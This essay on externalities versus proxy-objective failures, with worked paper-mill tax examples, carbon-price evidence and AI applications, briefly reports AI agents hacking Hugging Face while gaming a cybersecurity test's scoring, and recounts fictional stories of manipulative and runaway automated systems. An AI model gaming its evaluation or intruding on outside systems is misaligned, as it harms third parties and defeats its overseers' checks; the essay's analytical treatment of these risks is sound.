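# Which remedy fits which failure: taxes and liability, or better objectives and oversight

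## Two kinds of failure and the remedies proposed for each

Organisations, and the AI systems they run, can fail in two ways. They can harm people who have no say in their decisions, and they can pursue a faulty measure of success so hard that they undermine their own purposes. Economists and lawyers have long proposed taxes and legal damages as remedies for harm to others. Management scholars, and more recently AI researchers, have proposed better targets and closer supervision to deal with faulty measures.

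Suppose a paper mill discharges waste into a river whose water it does not use. The town on the river, much like the one in the Fraser Institute's *Resolving Disputes* (2023), has a water treatment plant, a riverside park and a launch for kayaks and fishing boats. The waste raises the townspeople's water treatment bills and spoils their time at the park and on the river, and the mill pays nothing. The mill may still be extremely well run, with managers who know what they want, measure it correctly and get it.

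In *Rethinking Optimization*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025) describe a hypothetical company that wants less idle time around the water cooler. It assigns every employee to one of several time slots, each with a limited capacity, and picks the schedule with the lowest total cost of delay. This shortens the queues, but the calculation ignores who meets whom, and the staggered slots break up the informal talk through which colleagues traded ideas and came to trust each other. In the example, this loss leads to tension, lower performance, resignations and worse customer service. The example is based on earlier research on informal contact at work, not on measurements of a real office, so it illustrates a mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect is.

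### Terms and three quantities

An externality is a cost (or benefit) that falls on someone outside a decision and that the decision-maker does not pay for, such as the mill's waste. A proxy is a measurable quantity that an organisation or AI system optimises in place of its real goal, as the office used delay in place of productivity. An objective failure is harm caused by a mismatch between the proxy and what the organisation or system was meant to achieve.

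Some failures are mixed, meaning that a faulty objective causes the conduct and part of the harm falls on outsiders. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, gives an example from Broward County, Florida, where three court-appointed experts examined each elderly or disabled person facing a competency hearing. A psychiatrist earned $325 for a finding of incapacity and $125 for a finding of competence. Of 598 proceedings that began and ended in 1993, 570 ended in a verdict of incapacity. We can't tell from that figure how much the fees mattered, since most people who reach such a hearing may really lack capacity. Still, the court wanted accuracy but paid more for a finding of incapacity, and any error harmed people who had no say in the fees.

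To distinguish the failures, this section uses V for what the organisation or system actually optimises, U for what is good for the organisation, and E for the cost to others.

| Case | V | U | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper mill | profit | profit | dirty water in the town |
| Water-cooler schedule | low cost of delay | a productive workforce | whatever employees lose without compensation |
| Broward hearings | fees, higher for a finding of incapacity | accurate findings | harm to people wrongly found incapable |

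The objective failure is the gap between V and U, meaning the difference between the course of action that scores best on V and the one that would do the organisation most good. This gap can't be found by subtraction, because V may be measured in minutes or test points while U is measured in money. E is the externality. The best course for everyone together is the one with the highest U − E, and an organisation that starts from V needs two corrections to reach it, first from V to U and then from U to U − E. The corrections can work against each other. If a bad sales target holds a polluter's output below the profitable level, a better target will raise both its profit and its pollution.

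The boundary between the organisation and the outside is partly a matter of choice. Nokhiz and colleagues call the whole water-cooler loss an externality, and they count employees as external stakeholders because the company left their goals out of the calculation and gave them no influence over it. In terms of U, V and E, the loss has two parts. The collaboration that the company needed belongs to U, and the companionship that employees valued for its own sake belongs to E. The label matters because "externality" usually suggests a tax as the remedy. For this case, though, Nokhiz and colleagues propose changing V by adding a term to the scheduling problem for each pair of employees, with a benefit if the two share a slot and a penalty if they do not.

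Economists call the costs that a decider imposes on itself by mistake "internalities". Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993), in *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, define an internality as a within-person externality, which occurs when people underweigh or ignore a consequence of their behaviour for themselves. They may not know of the consequence, not know how to respond to it, or discount it because it comes late.

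An earlier experiment they recount shows how strong the effect can be. Subjects had ten minutes to earn two cents per key press. One key always brought a wait two seconds shorter than the other, but the more often a subject had pressed it in the last ten choices, the longer the wait after either key. Always pressing the "fast" key earned only 67% of what a subject could earn by always pressing the slow one. None of the 17 subjects found the best strategy, and more than 40% pressed the fast key at least nine times in ten. In the 1993 experiments, explicit instructions on how to earn the most only partly reduced the habit. The damage an objective failure does to an organisation is also an internality, but it has a more specific cause, a measure that someone can change.

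### Costs to others: Pigou and Coase

The modern treatment of externalities goes back to the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920. Pigou compared what an extra unit of investment yields to the investor (its private net product) with what it yields to everyone (its social net product). Investors consider only the private product, so when the two diverge, self-interest no longer leads to the largest national income.

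In Pigou's typical case, one person provides a paid service to a second and incidentally harms others, who cannot enforce compensation. One of his examples was factory smoke, whose costs included damage to buildings and vegetables, laundry, and extra artificial light. A better contract between buyer and seller will not help, because the victims are not parties to it. The state can intervene, most obviously by taxing the harmful activity or paying a bounty on a beneficial one. Pigou cited existing cases, such as the special taxes that nearly every country put on alcohol.

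Forty years later, Ronald Coase attacked this tradition in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). He argued that harm is reciprocal, since protecting the neighbours from the smoke harms the factory, and that the real question is therefore which harm to allow. In his example, a cattle-raiser's steers stray onto a farmer's land, and a third steer destroys a further $3 worth of crops. If the cattle-raiser is liable, keeping that steer costs him $3 in damages. If he is not, the farmer will offer up to $3 to have the steer gone, and the cattle-raiser gives up that money by keeping the steer. The third steer costs its owner $3 either way, so the herd ends up the same size, though the law determines who pays whom.

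That result holds only if bargaining costs nothing, an assumption Coase called very unrealistic. People have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. If smoke drifts over a whole city, the bargain may never happen, and then the initial legal rule does affect what gets produced.

Coase saw two other remedies. Government can regulate directly, or one firm can own both activities, so that a manager's decision replaces the bargain. Single ownership can turn an externality into an objective failure. Once the same owner holds the cattle and the crops, the trampled wheat moves from E into U. But if that owner pays the herdsmen by the head of cattle, they have no more reason than before to keep the steers off the wheat.

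### Rewarding the wrong thing: Kerr and Goodhart

Steven Kerr, a management scholar, first published his article in 1975 and updated it in 1995. One of his cases is an insurance company's claims division, which wanted accurate payments and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Patients who received too little complained, while those who received too much often kept quiet, so new clerks soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" The pay scheme made things worse by encouraging attendance rather than the performance the company wanted. Outstanding work brought a 5% raise, ordinary work 4% and gross negligence 3%, but three absences or late arrivals within six months cost an employee the entire raise.

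Kerr suggested several causes, including managers' fascination with simple "objective" criteria, the fact that some parts of a job are easier to see than others, and hypocrisy. In cases of hypocrisy, the people who set the reward are getting exactly what they want, whatever they say in public. This complicates diagnosis, because V and U then agree and there is no faulty measure to repair. Kerr's cases and anecdotes show that such reward systems exist in many fields, but not how common they are.

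Also in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing on monetary policy, observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces this wording to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern, whose 1997 article *'Improving ratings'* was about the audit of British universities.

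The law covers several mechanisms, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four:

- If the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest noise. No inexact measure escapes this.
- Strong selection can push the proxy into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds.
- Someone can act on the measure without touching the goal, like a teacher who alters grades.
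- Other people with aims of their own can respond to the measure. In a story that may not be true, colonial officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

A proxy can be inexact without causing an objective failure. Majka and El-Mhamdi model the goal, the proxy and the discrepancy between them, and ask what happens to the goal as the proxy rises without limit. If the goal and the discrepancy both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more, the goal keeps rising too, even though its correlation with the proxy falls to zero among the highest scores. If the discrepancy is also independent of the goal and has half its variance, the goal rises by an average of about two thirds of a unit for each unit the proxy rises. In another of their cases, extreme discrepancies are much more common and tend to accompany low values of the goal, and the expected value of the goal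 falls towards zero as the proxy rises. The outcome depends heavily on how the discrepancy behaves at the extremes, which organisations rarely know in advance.

### Five remedies

Three of the remedies on offer are aimed at E:

- A Pigouvian tax charges for an activity at a rate equal to the harm that one more unit of it does to others. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the idea to AI activity and adds the standard warning that too low a tax leaves part of the harm unpriced.
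- Liability makes whoever caused the harm pay damages afterwards, either in every case (strict liability) or only if they failed to take reasonable care (negligence).
- Payment rules between agents fix in advance who pays whom and for what, so that self-interested parties reach a good joint outcome. Economists call the design of such rules mechanism design.

The other two are aimed at the gap between V and U:

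- Objective redesign changes the targets, pay scheme or training reward that an organisation or AI system optimises.
- Monitoring and internal controls leave the objective in place and limit what people or systems can do in pursuit of it, through checks, approvals, audits and the power to stop an action.

### Why AI systems raise both problems

Developers cannot write most of what they want into a formula, so they train AI systems on proxies such as test scores or human ratings. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that Goodhart effects matter more as optimisation becomes more powerful, which makes them especially critical for AI. People also adapt to the systems that assess them. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023) argues that lenders' use of scoring algorithms to allocate consumer credit runs directly into Goodhart's law, because borrowers who know that a score decides their loan have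 a reason to try to raise the score.

These systems also affect people who had no part in building them. Nokhiz and colleagues consider a company that ranks job applicants with a model trained on its past hiring. The model scores applicants by how closely they resemble earlier hires, but the company wants the best candidates, so V differs from U. If past hiring was biased, qualified applicants lose interviews, and that harm counts toward E. Nokhiz and colleagues cite Amazon's automated recruitment system, which was biased against women.

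In a more drastic case in 2026, OpenAI's agents carried out a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the hack. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, the agents had set out to get around the scoring system of a cybersecurity test. The objective was faulty and an outside company bore part of the harm, so this was a mixed failure.

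Penalties also need an extra step to change an AI system's behavior. A fine or court judgment applies to the developer, but the system keeps doing what its training rewarded until someone changes that training or blocks the action.

### The matching claim

Together, the two traditions suggest that a remedy works when it acts on the gap that causes the harm. A tax should make the paper mill pollute less, because the mill optimises profit and the tax comes out of profit. More accurate accounts would leave the river as dirty as before. In the office, a charge for lost conversation would appear in the company's books, but the scheduler would go on minimising delay. Adding a new term to the scheduling problem would change the schedule.

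The claim could be wrong, or at least too simple. A large enough fine might push a company to fix its own measures, so a remedy aimed at E would close the gap between V and U. In a mixed failure, closing one gap may be enough if outsiders were hurt only because the objective was faulty.

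## How to tell which failure is present

Choosing a remedy takes a diagnosis, and the harm alone seldom provides one. Waste in a river looks the same whether the mill saves money by dumping it or loses money through a leak that its managers never measure. Three questions help to separate the two cases:

- Who pays for the harm?
- Would the organisation change course if it saw every consequence for itself?
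- Would someone who owned both the organisation and everything it damages still do the same thing?

### Who pays?

The first step is to list the costs and who bears them. The town bears the cost of the paper mill's waste, while the company itself bears much of the water-cooler loss.

Such a list has no natural end. Epstein (2018), in *Positive and Negative Externalities in Real Estate Development*, notes that the broadest definition of an externality covers any effect of one party's activities on another's welfare. Under that definition, every sale that one shop wins would harm the shop that lost it. Epstein counts only the kinds of harm that courts recognise, which leaves out losses from ordinary competition. E also excludes burdens that people knowingly accept. Someone who buys a house with a known restriction on its use can offer a lower price for it, so the seller bears the cost. E should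 include only uncompensated costs to people who never agreed to them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. An investigator is also most likely to miss these harms, so a short list of victims is weak evidence that E is small. In a more visible example from the report, an AI system produces intimate images of people without their consent, and the victims may be neither its developers nor its users.

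Knowing who is harmed isn't enough to tell which failure is present, because a faulty measure can hurt outsiders too, as the fees in the Broward County hearings may have done.

### Would it change course if it saw everything?

An organisation has an objective failure if its owners would change a decision after seeing a complete and accurate forecast of its effects on them, now and later. Given this forecast, the company with the water cooler would drop its time slots. The paper mill would carry on, and so would Kerr's hypocritical managers, who already get what they want from the reward system.

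Outsiders can easily mistake an unusual preference for an error. Around 2009, compact fluorescent bulbs made up only 11% of the light bulbs in American homes, although their energy savings quickly repaid the higher purchase price. Buyers may have overlooked the savings, or they may have disliked the light, the slow start and the mercury that a broken bulb can release. Allcott, Mullainathan and Taubinsky (2012), in *Externalities, Internalities, and the Targeting of Energy Policy*, ran an experiment at a large home improvement retailer to separate these explanations. They told shoppers about each bulb's energy costs and used the response to estimate how much uninformed shoppers undervalued the savings. Shoppers who switch after learning the costs had probably made a mistake, while those who still want the old bulb probably have other reasons.

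An organisation can run a similar trial by showing its managers the figures they have been missing. They have to reach someone who cares about U and can change V. Kerr's claims clerks could learn how much the overpayments cost the company and still have every reason to pay when in doubt. For an AI system, the people to inform are those who set its training reward or decide where it runs.

### Would a single owner still do it?

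Epstein imagines one person who owns a large plot of land and plans to sell it in parcels. A noisy workshop would lower the price of the house next door, so the owner has a reason to write noise limits into the sale contracts. Similarly, someone who owned the paper mill, the waterworks and the riverside park would discharge less waste, because each extra tonne would cost money elsewhere in the business. This owner might still discharge some waste if doing so was worth more to the mill than it cost the town, and a well-set tax would allow the same amount.

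A single owner with complete information would correct both a bad measure and an externality. To isolate the externality, an investigator has to compare the single owner with an organisation that already has full information about its own interests. Otherwise, the investigator could mistake a leak that costs a mill money for dumping.

The test also has a weakness that Danzon (1993), in *Comment on Epstein, "Holdouts, Externalities, and the Single Owner"*, identified in Epstein's earlier work. It amounts to adding up everyone's gains and losses, whoever receives them, and it "begs the question of whose preferences this owner adopts". Danzon discusses a dispute over a cave that runs under one person's land and opens on another's. If the surface owner holds the rights to the cave and greatly values quiet, the most valuable use may be to leave it alone. If the owner of the mouth holds them, the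 surface owner has to pay to keep tourists out, and may not have the money. The "best" use can therefore depend on who had the rights to begin with. This matters little for a town's water bills but a great deal for a person wrongly found incapable, whose loss no one should measure by what that person could afford to pay.

### A worked example

A second paper mill is run less well than the first. Its managers choose a daily output of x tonnes. Amounts below are in thousands of dollars a day. The managers' bonus depends on a measure of profit that leaves out wear on the machines, which costs the mill 4 per tonne. The mill's waste costs the town another 4 per tonne.

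- V = 16x − x² is the measure that the managers maximise.
- U = 12x − x² is the mill's true profit.
- E = 4x is the town's loss.

Because of the x² term, each extra tonne brings in less than the one before. At an output of x, V rises at a rate of 16 − 2x per extra tonne, which falls to zero at x = 8, so the managers produce 8 tonnes. By the same calculation, the best output is 6 tonnes for the mill alone and 4 tonnes for the mill and town together, where U − E = 8x − x².

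At 8 tonnes the mill earns 32 and the town loses 32, so the net gain (U − E) is zero. It rises to 12 at 6 tonnes and 16 at 4 tonnes. With full information, the mill would cut its output from 8 tonnes to 6 in its own interest, and a single owner of the mill and the river would cut it further to 4. The failure is mixed, because the bad measure and the externality each add two tonnes.

| Remedy | Output x | Profit before charge (U) | Town's loss (E) | U − E | Profit after charge |
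|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 32 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Charge of 4 per tonne, included in V | 6 | 36 | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Redesigned objective | 6 | 36 | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| Charge of 4 and redesigned objective | 4 | 32 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Charge of 4 per tonne, left out of V | 8 | 32 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Charge of 8 per tonne, included in V | 4 | 32 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Charge of 8 and redesigned objective | 2 | 20 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

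A charge of 4 changes the managers' measure to 12x − x², and output falls to 6. Redesign alone also lowers output to 6, and only the two remedies together lower it to 4. A regulator who saw output fall by a quarter after a new tax might conclude that the problem was solved, even though the managers were still leaving out half of the costs they had ignored before.

The charge does not change output if it never enters V. If the accounts department pays the bill and the bonus formula stays the same, the managers go on producing 8 tonnes, and the charge of 32 takes the mill's whole profit. The town may receive the money, but its river is no cleaner. If only part of the charge enters V, output falls only part of the way.

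Doubling the charge to 8 brings output to 4 without any change to the bonus, but it leaves the mill with no profit, even though the mill and town together gain 16 from its operation. The charge also becomes too high if the mill later corrects the managers' objective. The managers would then subtract 8 per tonne from a measure that already includes machine wear, and output would fall to 2. The mill has a reason to make that correction, since its profit after the charge would rise from 0 to 4. A tax that makes up for a bad measure has to come down when the measure improves, but the tax authority may never hear about a new bonus formula.

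The results differ if the bad measure makes managers too cautious. Suppose they maximise 8x − x² while the true profit and the town's loss stay the same. They produce 4 tonnes, which happens to be the best output for everyone. A charge of 4 alone would cut output to 2 tonnes and a better measure alone would raise it to 6, and either change would lower U − E from 16 to 12.

Real diagnoses are harder because the investigator doesn't have three formulas in the same units. Even a rough idea of which way each failure pushes output is still useful. A single remedy will usually help somewhat if the bad measure and the externality both push output up, but it can do damage if they push in opposite directions.

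### One instrument per target

A rule from the economist Jan Tinbergen bears on this choice. In *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies* (1952), he treated a policy problem as a set of equations in which the government fixes the results it wants and solves for its policy settings. A government with two independent targets therefore generally needs at least two instruments, since a single setting will rarely hit both.

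The charge of 8 corrected for two failures without breaking the rule, because output was the only target. Suppose the government also wants mills to stay in business whenever they do more good than harm. The charge of 8 doesn't meet this second target, because it leaves a mill with no profit and so no reason to stay open. A charge of 4 with a redesigned objective meets both targets. Both the charge and the redesign affect output, which the rule allows because it is only about the number of instruments.

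The revised version of *Energy Policy with Externalities and Internalities* (2012), by Allcott and his co-authors, models a case of this kind for cars. Some buyers in the model give a dollar of fuel costs less weight than a dollar of the car's price, so they choose cars that use more fuel than the ones they would pick if they counted both costs fully. The extra cost to themselves is an internality, and the fuel they burn also harms other people.

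A fuel tax equal to the harm to others makes cars that burn more fuel less attractive, so some buyers switch to more efficient cars that would have suited them better even without the tax. The three economists call this extra gain the "internality dividend". In their simulations of the American car market, it could more than double the social gain from a carbon tax. Drivers could be better off even without counting the climate benefit. The first version of the paper put their gain at $6.90 for each metric ton of carbon dioxide avoided, assuming the government returns the tax revenue to consumers.

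The dividend arises because the buyers' mistake and the externality both push the market towards cars that use too much fuel. If buyers overvalued fuel costs, the tax would make their mistake worse, and if the mistake were large enough, the tax could leave society worse off. The evidence on which way buyers err is mixed. Allcott and colleagues cite a review of 25 studies, of which 12 suggested that buyers undervalue fuel costs, five that they overvalue them, and eight that the average buyer values them correctly. The doubling therefore applies to a market where buyers do undervalue fuel costs.

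Even when one tax helps with both failures, it is rarely the best policy alone. Choosing a car and deciding how far to drive are separate decisions, and a fuel tax high enough to make inattentive buyers choose the right car would also make them drive too little. The best combination in the simulations was a fuel tax 15% below the harm to others, together with a subsidy that cut the price of a car doing 25 miles per gallon by about $700 relative to one doing 20. The subsidy is large because buyers who largely ignore fuel costs also largely ignore a tax on fuel. This is a milder form of the problem with the mill managers, whose bonus formula left out the charge.

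A simpler policy captured 94 to 99% of the gains from the best combination. It set the fuel tax equal to the harm to others and based the subsidy on how strongly buyers responded to fuel costs compared with purchase prices. In this market, at least, a policymaker could set each instrument by looking mainly at the failure it was meant to address.

Another difficulty is that only some people make the mistake. Suppose half the mills use the faulty bonus formula and the other half measure their profits correctly. The first group needs a charge of 8 and the second a charge of 4. The best uniform charge is 6, which leads the first group to produce 5 tonnes and the second 3. Each mill then creates a social value of 15, when 16 is possible. Redesigning the objective in the first group would let a charge of 4 work for every mill.

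But regulators often can't redesign a company's objective. Bennear and Stavins (2007) argue in *Second-best theory and the use of multiple policy instruments* that several instruments can be justified even for a single environmental problem when policymakers can correct only some of the market failures involved, or when politics rules out the ideal policy. If the government can't change the bonus formula, a charge somewhat above the harm to others may be the best remedy left.

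### Two objections to the distinction

One objection is that any harm inside an organisation can be redescribed as an externality between its departments. At the second mill, for example, production managers earn bonuses for high output while the maintenance department pays for the worn machines. Herrnstein and colleagues' concept of an internality applies the same idea within one person.

The redescription is accurate, and the mill could act on it by charging the production managers 4 for every tonne. Their objective would then be V − 4x, which equals U, so this internal "tax" is equivalent to redesigning the objective.

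The opposite objection is that every externality is a badly specified social objective. Society allows firms to pursue profit because profit often accompanies producing things people want. Pollution is a case where profit fails as a proxy. Nokhiz and colleagues put both kinds of remedy into one formula. They begin with the cost that an organisation minimises, add a weighted penalty for harm to outsiders, and subtract a weighted term for benefits to them. At a separate regulatory level, they add taxes and subtract subsidies, so a tax and a penalty term are both additions to the function.

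Both objections are right that the boundary can move, as it did in the water-cooler case. For a council that ran the whole river valley, even the waste would be part of U.

The distinction still helps identify who would want the repair and who could make it. Moving the second mill from 8 tonnes to 6 raises its profit by 4, and its owners have the authority to rewrite the bonus formula, so they may need only a good accountant. Moving from 6 tonnes to 4 lowers the mill's profit by 4 and saves the town 8. The owners have no financial reason to make this second cut unless someone pays, sues or taxes them. For most practical purposes, then, the boundary should be drawn around whoever can change the objective and keeps the resulting gain or loss.

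### Employees and users

Harm to employees can fall partly under U and partly under E. Employees can demand higher pay for unpleasant work, or leave, and either response shifts some of the harm back to the employer, where it counts as part of U. If they don't know about a danger, or can't easily find another job, they bear the rest, which counts as E.

Users can also leave, but their complaints may not reach the company best placed to act. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that supplies a large language model to several competing firms, which sell products based on it. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may still invest too little, because it isn't fully paid for the benefits of its safety work. In such a market, the same harm to a user could count fully in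 the product firm's U but only partly in the provider's. This is a theoretical result, and actual companies may have other reasons to protect users.

Two fictional stories in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) show why the company's knowledge matters as well. In one, a technology company releases an email assistant that learns from how often people send its suggested replies. Users send more of its suggestions when they are nervous about offending others, so the assistant teaches them to keep secrets and distrust each other. The company never wanted this, and wishes it had asked users how they felt about their email. In the other, a company learns from automated testing that it can gain users by making them create problems for one another that only its products can solve. Some employees object, but the company keeps the strategy because it is profitable.

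The users suffer in much the same way in both cases. The email company would act differently if it saw the consequences, so its case is an objective failure. The second company has heard the complaints and continues, so its harm to users is an externality even though they are its customers.

### Sorting harms by accountability

These stories belong to a wider classification. Critch and Russell, both AI researchers, sort large-scale harms from AI by asking whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted as a unified group, and whether they meant to cause it. The answers lead to six types:

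1. No identifiable group is mainly accountable for the technology.
2. The creators did not expect a major effect on society.
3. They expected a large effect but did not expect it to be harmful.
4. They anticipated harm and allowed it as a side effect of pursuing profit or influence.
5. Criminals used AI to cause harm deliberately.
6. States used it as a weapon or for law enforcement.

Unexpected harm (types 2 and 3) often points to a faulty objective or a mistaken forecast, while wilful indifference (type 4) often points to an externality. The match is imperfect because a developer can fail to foresee a harm that would fall only on others. A better forecast would then change the developer's conduct only if it cared about the victims. Deliberate attacks fit neither failure, because the attacker wants the harm.

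All three tests are hard to apply to the first type, because there may be no single decision-maker. Critch and Russell's real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. Each firm's algorithm might have had a sensible objective. Setting a charge for any one firm would have required working out its share of the joint effect.

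### Is catastrophic AI risk an externality?

On one view, an AI catastrophe that killed everyone is a poor example of an externality, because it would kill the developers too. A developer who understood the danger would have a strong personal reason to stop, so those who carry on must be mistaken about the risk. The remedy would then be better forecasts and testing, with little need for a tax. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's) raises the risks, makes opponents more likely to race, and may bring smaller benefits than it seems to. If so, racing is against the racer's own interests.

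AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) explains how someone could knowingly use a dangerous AI system even though they dislike the risk. Most of the harm from extinction would fall on other people, while the benefit of using the system can be immediate and personal. In one example, an AI lawyer costs $100 and a human lawyer costs $10,000. The client believes that using such systems gradually takes power away from humanity, but hiring the AI lawyer once saves them $9,900 and adds very little to the problem.

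In another example, a developer thinks a new model has a 1% chance of threatening humanity's existence. Cancelling the project would badly damage the developer's career, and the developer values humanity's future less than ten times as much as that career. The developer therefore gives the 1% risk less weight than the loss of a tenth of a career, and goes ahead with the project.

Extending this example shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose the developer values humanity's future as much as ten careers and would lose one by cancelling. The developer will then accept any risk below 10%. If the true risk is 20% but the developer believes it is 1%, accurate information would stop the project, so the failure is an error of belief. If the true risk is 1%, better information changes nothing. Someone who gave full weight to other people's lives would accept only a far smaller risk, so the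 failure is an externality. Both failures can be present at once, because a developer who cancels a project after learning that its risk is 20% would still approve the next one at 9%.

Competition further weakens the personal reason to stop. AI Impacts notes that if people expect others to take the same risk anyway, their own restraint appears to achieve very little. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models this with two developers racing towards AGI. Each compares going first with letting the other go first. If the system causes a catastrophe, both lose an amount D, whoever deployed it. D therefore cancels out of the comparison, so the choice depends on the prize for being first, and a larger potential catastrophe does not slow the race.

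The two developers in this model understand the danger, and each counts its own ruin in full. They still deploy too early because the total loss is 2D and each ignores the other's share. A single owner of both companies would wait. The risk is therefore an externality between the developers, even though it would ruin both of them.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that the winner takes nearly everything and that holding back does not protect a developer from its rival's mistakes. If one developer were much more careful than the other, or if restraint by one led the other to slow down, D would no longer cancel. Tan contrasts the model with earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players can still choose whether to start a race, and cooperation can be stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. So part of the disagreement with *Against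 racing to AGI* is about how rivals would respond to restraint, which neither a tax nor a more accurate estimate of D would resolve.

Another story in *TASRA* combines a faulty objective with an externality and leaves nobody clearly in charge. Competing companies automate their management with software that learned its goals by imitating business leaders. Those goals, a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, are a proxy for what people wanted from the companies. The automated firms trade increasingly with each other, until their production no longer depends on people and begins to use up the land, water and air that people need. By then even the firms' boards can't tell whether the companies still serve humanity. Better goals for one company would not be enough, because slower and more cautious firms lose business to the rest. Critch and Russell conclude that this pattern calls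 for new norms and regulators able to watch the system as a whole.

Developers who gain from going ahead may also find reasons to believe it is safe. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists profit and national security among the pressures behind the race to build powerful AI, along with the human tendency to think in ways that serve our interests and let us see ourselves as good. If that tendency strongly affects developers, more information will change their conduct less than the full-information test suggests, and a charge that made risky projects less profitable might also make it easier for developers to admit the dangers.

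## Taxes on harm to others

To set a Pigouvian tax, the government has to measure the harm done by each unit of the taxed activity. It then charges that amount per unit, and the payer looks for the cheapest way to reduce the tax.

Suppose two paper mills discharge waste that does 4 of harm per tonne (in thousands of dollars, as before). Cutting *a* tonnes costs the newer mill *a*²/2, while cutting *b* tonnes costs the older mill *b*². Under a tax of 4 per tonne, each mill keeps cutting until one more tonne would cost it 4. The newer mill cuts 4 tonnes at a cost of 8, and the older one cuts 2 tonnes at a cost of 4. Together they cut 6 tonnes for 12. If a regulator ordered each mill to cut 3 tonnes, the same reduction would cost 13.5. The tax is cheaper because the newer mill, which can cut waste at lower cost, makes more of the cuts, and the tax office doesn't need to know either mill's costs.

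The tax base (what is taxed) matters as much as the rate. A charge per tonne of waste gives a paper mill a reason both to make less paper and to install a filter, while a charge per tonne of paper only gives it a reason to make less paper.

In the simplest theory, the right tax rate equals the harm. *Prices versus Quantities Revisited*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, finds that this holds when a tax is cheap to run and nobody minds who ends up paying it. London's congestion charge was very expensive to run, so planners had to know both the harm done by each extra car and how many drivers would stay away, because a scheme that barely reduced traffic would not have justified its fixed costs.

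### Evidence from carbon prices

Carbon pricing is the best field test of the idea because governments have done it for more than thirty years. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*, screened 16,748 studies and kept 80 that estimated the effect of introducing a carbon price. Most of these compared actual emissions with an estimate of what emissions would have been without the price. The 80 studies yielded 483 estimates for 21 schemes. Some schemes were taxes and others were trading systems, in which firms buy and sell a limited number of permits to emit.

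On average, introducing a carbon price cut emissions by 10.4%. Journals tend to publish striking results more readily than weak ones, and correcting for this lowered the average to 6.8% (95% confidence interval 5.6 to 8.1%). The reviewers judged that 46% of the studies had a medium or high risk of bias, but dropping those studies hardly changed the average. British Columbia's carbon tax, which covers about 70% of the province's emissions, cut them by an estimated 5.4% (interval 1.2 to 9.6%) at an average price of $18 a ton.

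So firms and households do respond to a price on harm, even a low one. But higher prices did not always bring larger cuts, contrary to the simple theory. China's pilot trading schemes cut emissions by 13.1% at average prices below $10 a ton, while the European Union's scheme cut them by 7.3% at about $20. Across all the schemes, neither the price level nor the choice between a tax and trading explained the differences in effect. Perhaps some economies could cut emissions more cheaply. Only nine of the studies measured how emissions respond to the level of the price, so the evidence that a price reduces emissions is much better than the evidence on how high to set it.

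### How much of the tax reaches the decision

The mill managers ignored a charge that their bonus formula left out. Pass-through, written m, is the share of a charge that reaches the measure being optimised. (Economists also use the word for the share of a tax that a seller adds to its prices, which is a different matter.)

Farhi and Gabaix (2020), in *Optimal Taxation with Behavioral Agents*, worked out what partial pass-through does to the right tax. Their payers are consumers who overlook part of a tax, so that someone facing a tax of τ acts as if it were mτ. If each unit does harm ξ to others, the government wants the tax that people feel to equal the harm. That means mτ = ξ, or

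τ = ξ/m.

A harm of 4 requires a tax of 8 if half of the tax affects the decision that causes the harm, and no tax is high enough if none of it does.

Payers usually differ, and a single rate can't suit them all. Each payer's error is the gap between the harm and the tax it feels, ξ − mτ. In the simplest version of the model, the loss to society grows with the square of that gap. The rate with the smallest average loss is then

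τ = E[ξm]/E[m²],

where E followed by square brackets means an average over payers, not the cost to outsiders.

Suppose each mill in a group earns a true profit of 12x − x² from x tonnes of paper and causes harm of 4 per tonne, so each mill's socially best output is 4 tonnes. The managers' measure is accurate except that it includes the full tax at half the mills (m = 1) and only half the tax at the others (m = 0.5). Since ξ is 4 at every mill, the average of ξm is 3. The average of m² is 0.625, so the best tax rate is 3/0.625 = 4.8 per tonne.

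| Tax per tonne | Tax felt by each group | Output of each group | Average loss per mill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 and 2 | 4 and 5 | 0.50 |
| 4.8 | 4.8 and 2.4 | 3.6 and 4.8 | 0.40 |
| 5.33 | 5.33 and 2.67 | 3.33 and 4.67 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 8 and 4 | 2 and 4 | 2.00 |

At a rate of 4.8, the first group produces too little and the second too much. Dividing the harm by the average pass-through of 0.75 gives 5.33, which is too high because the mills that face the whole tax already produce too little and cut output the most when the rate rises.

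The best rate also depends on which mills do the most harm. If the harm still averages 4, but mills with full pass-through do 6 per tonne and the others do 2, the best rate rises to 5.6. If the mills that respond less to the tax are the dirtier ones, it falls to 4, because a higher rate would mostly affect the cleaner mills.

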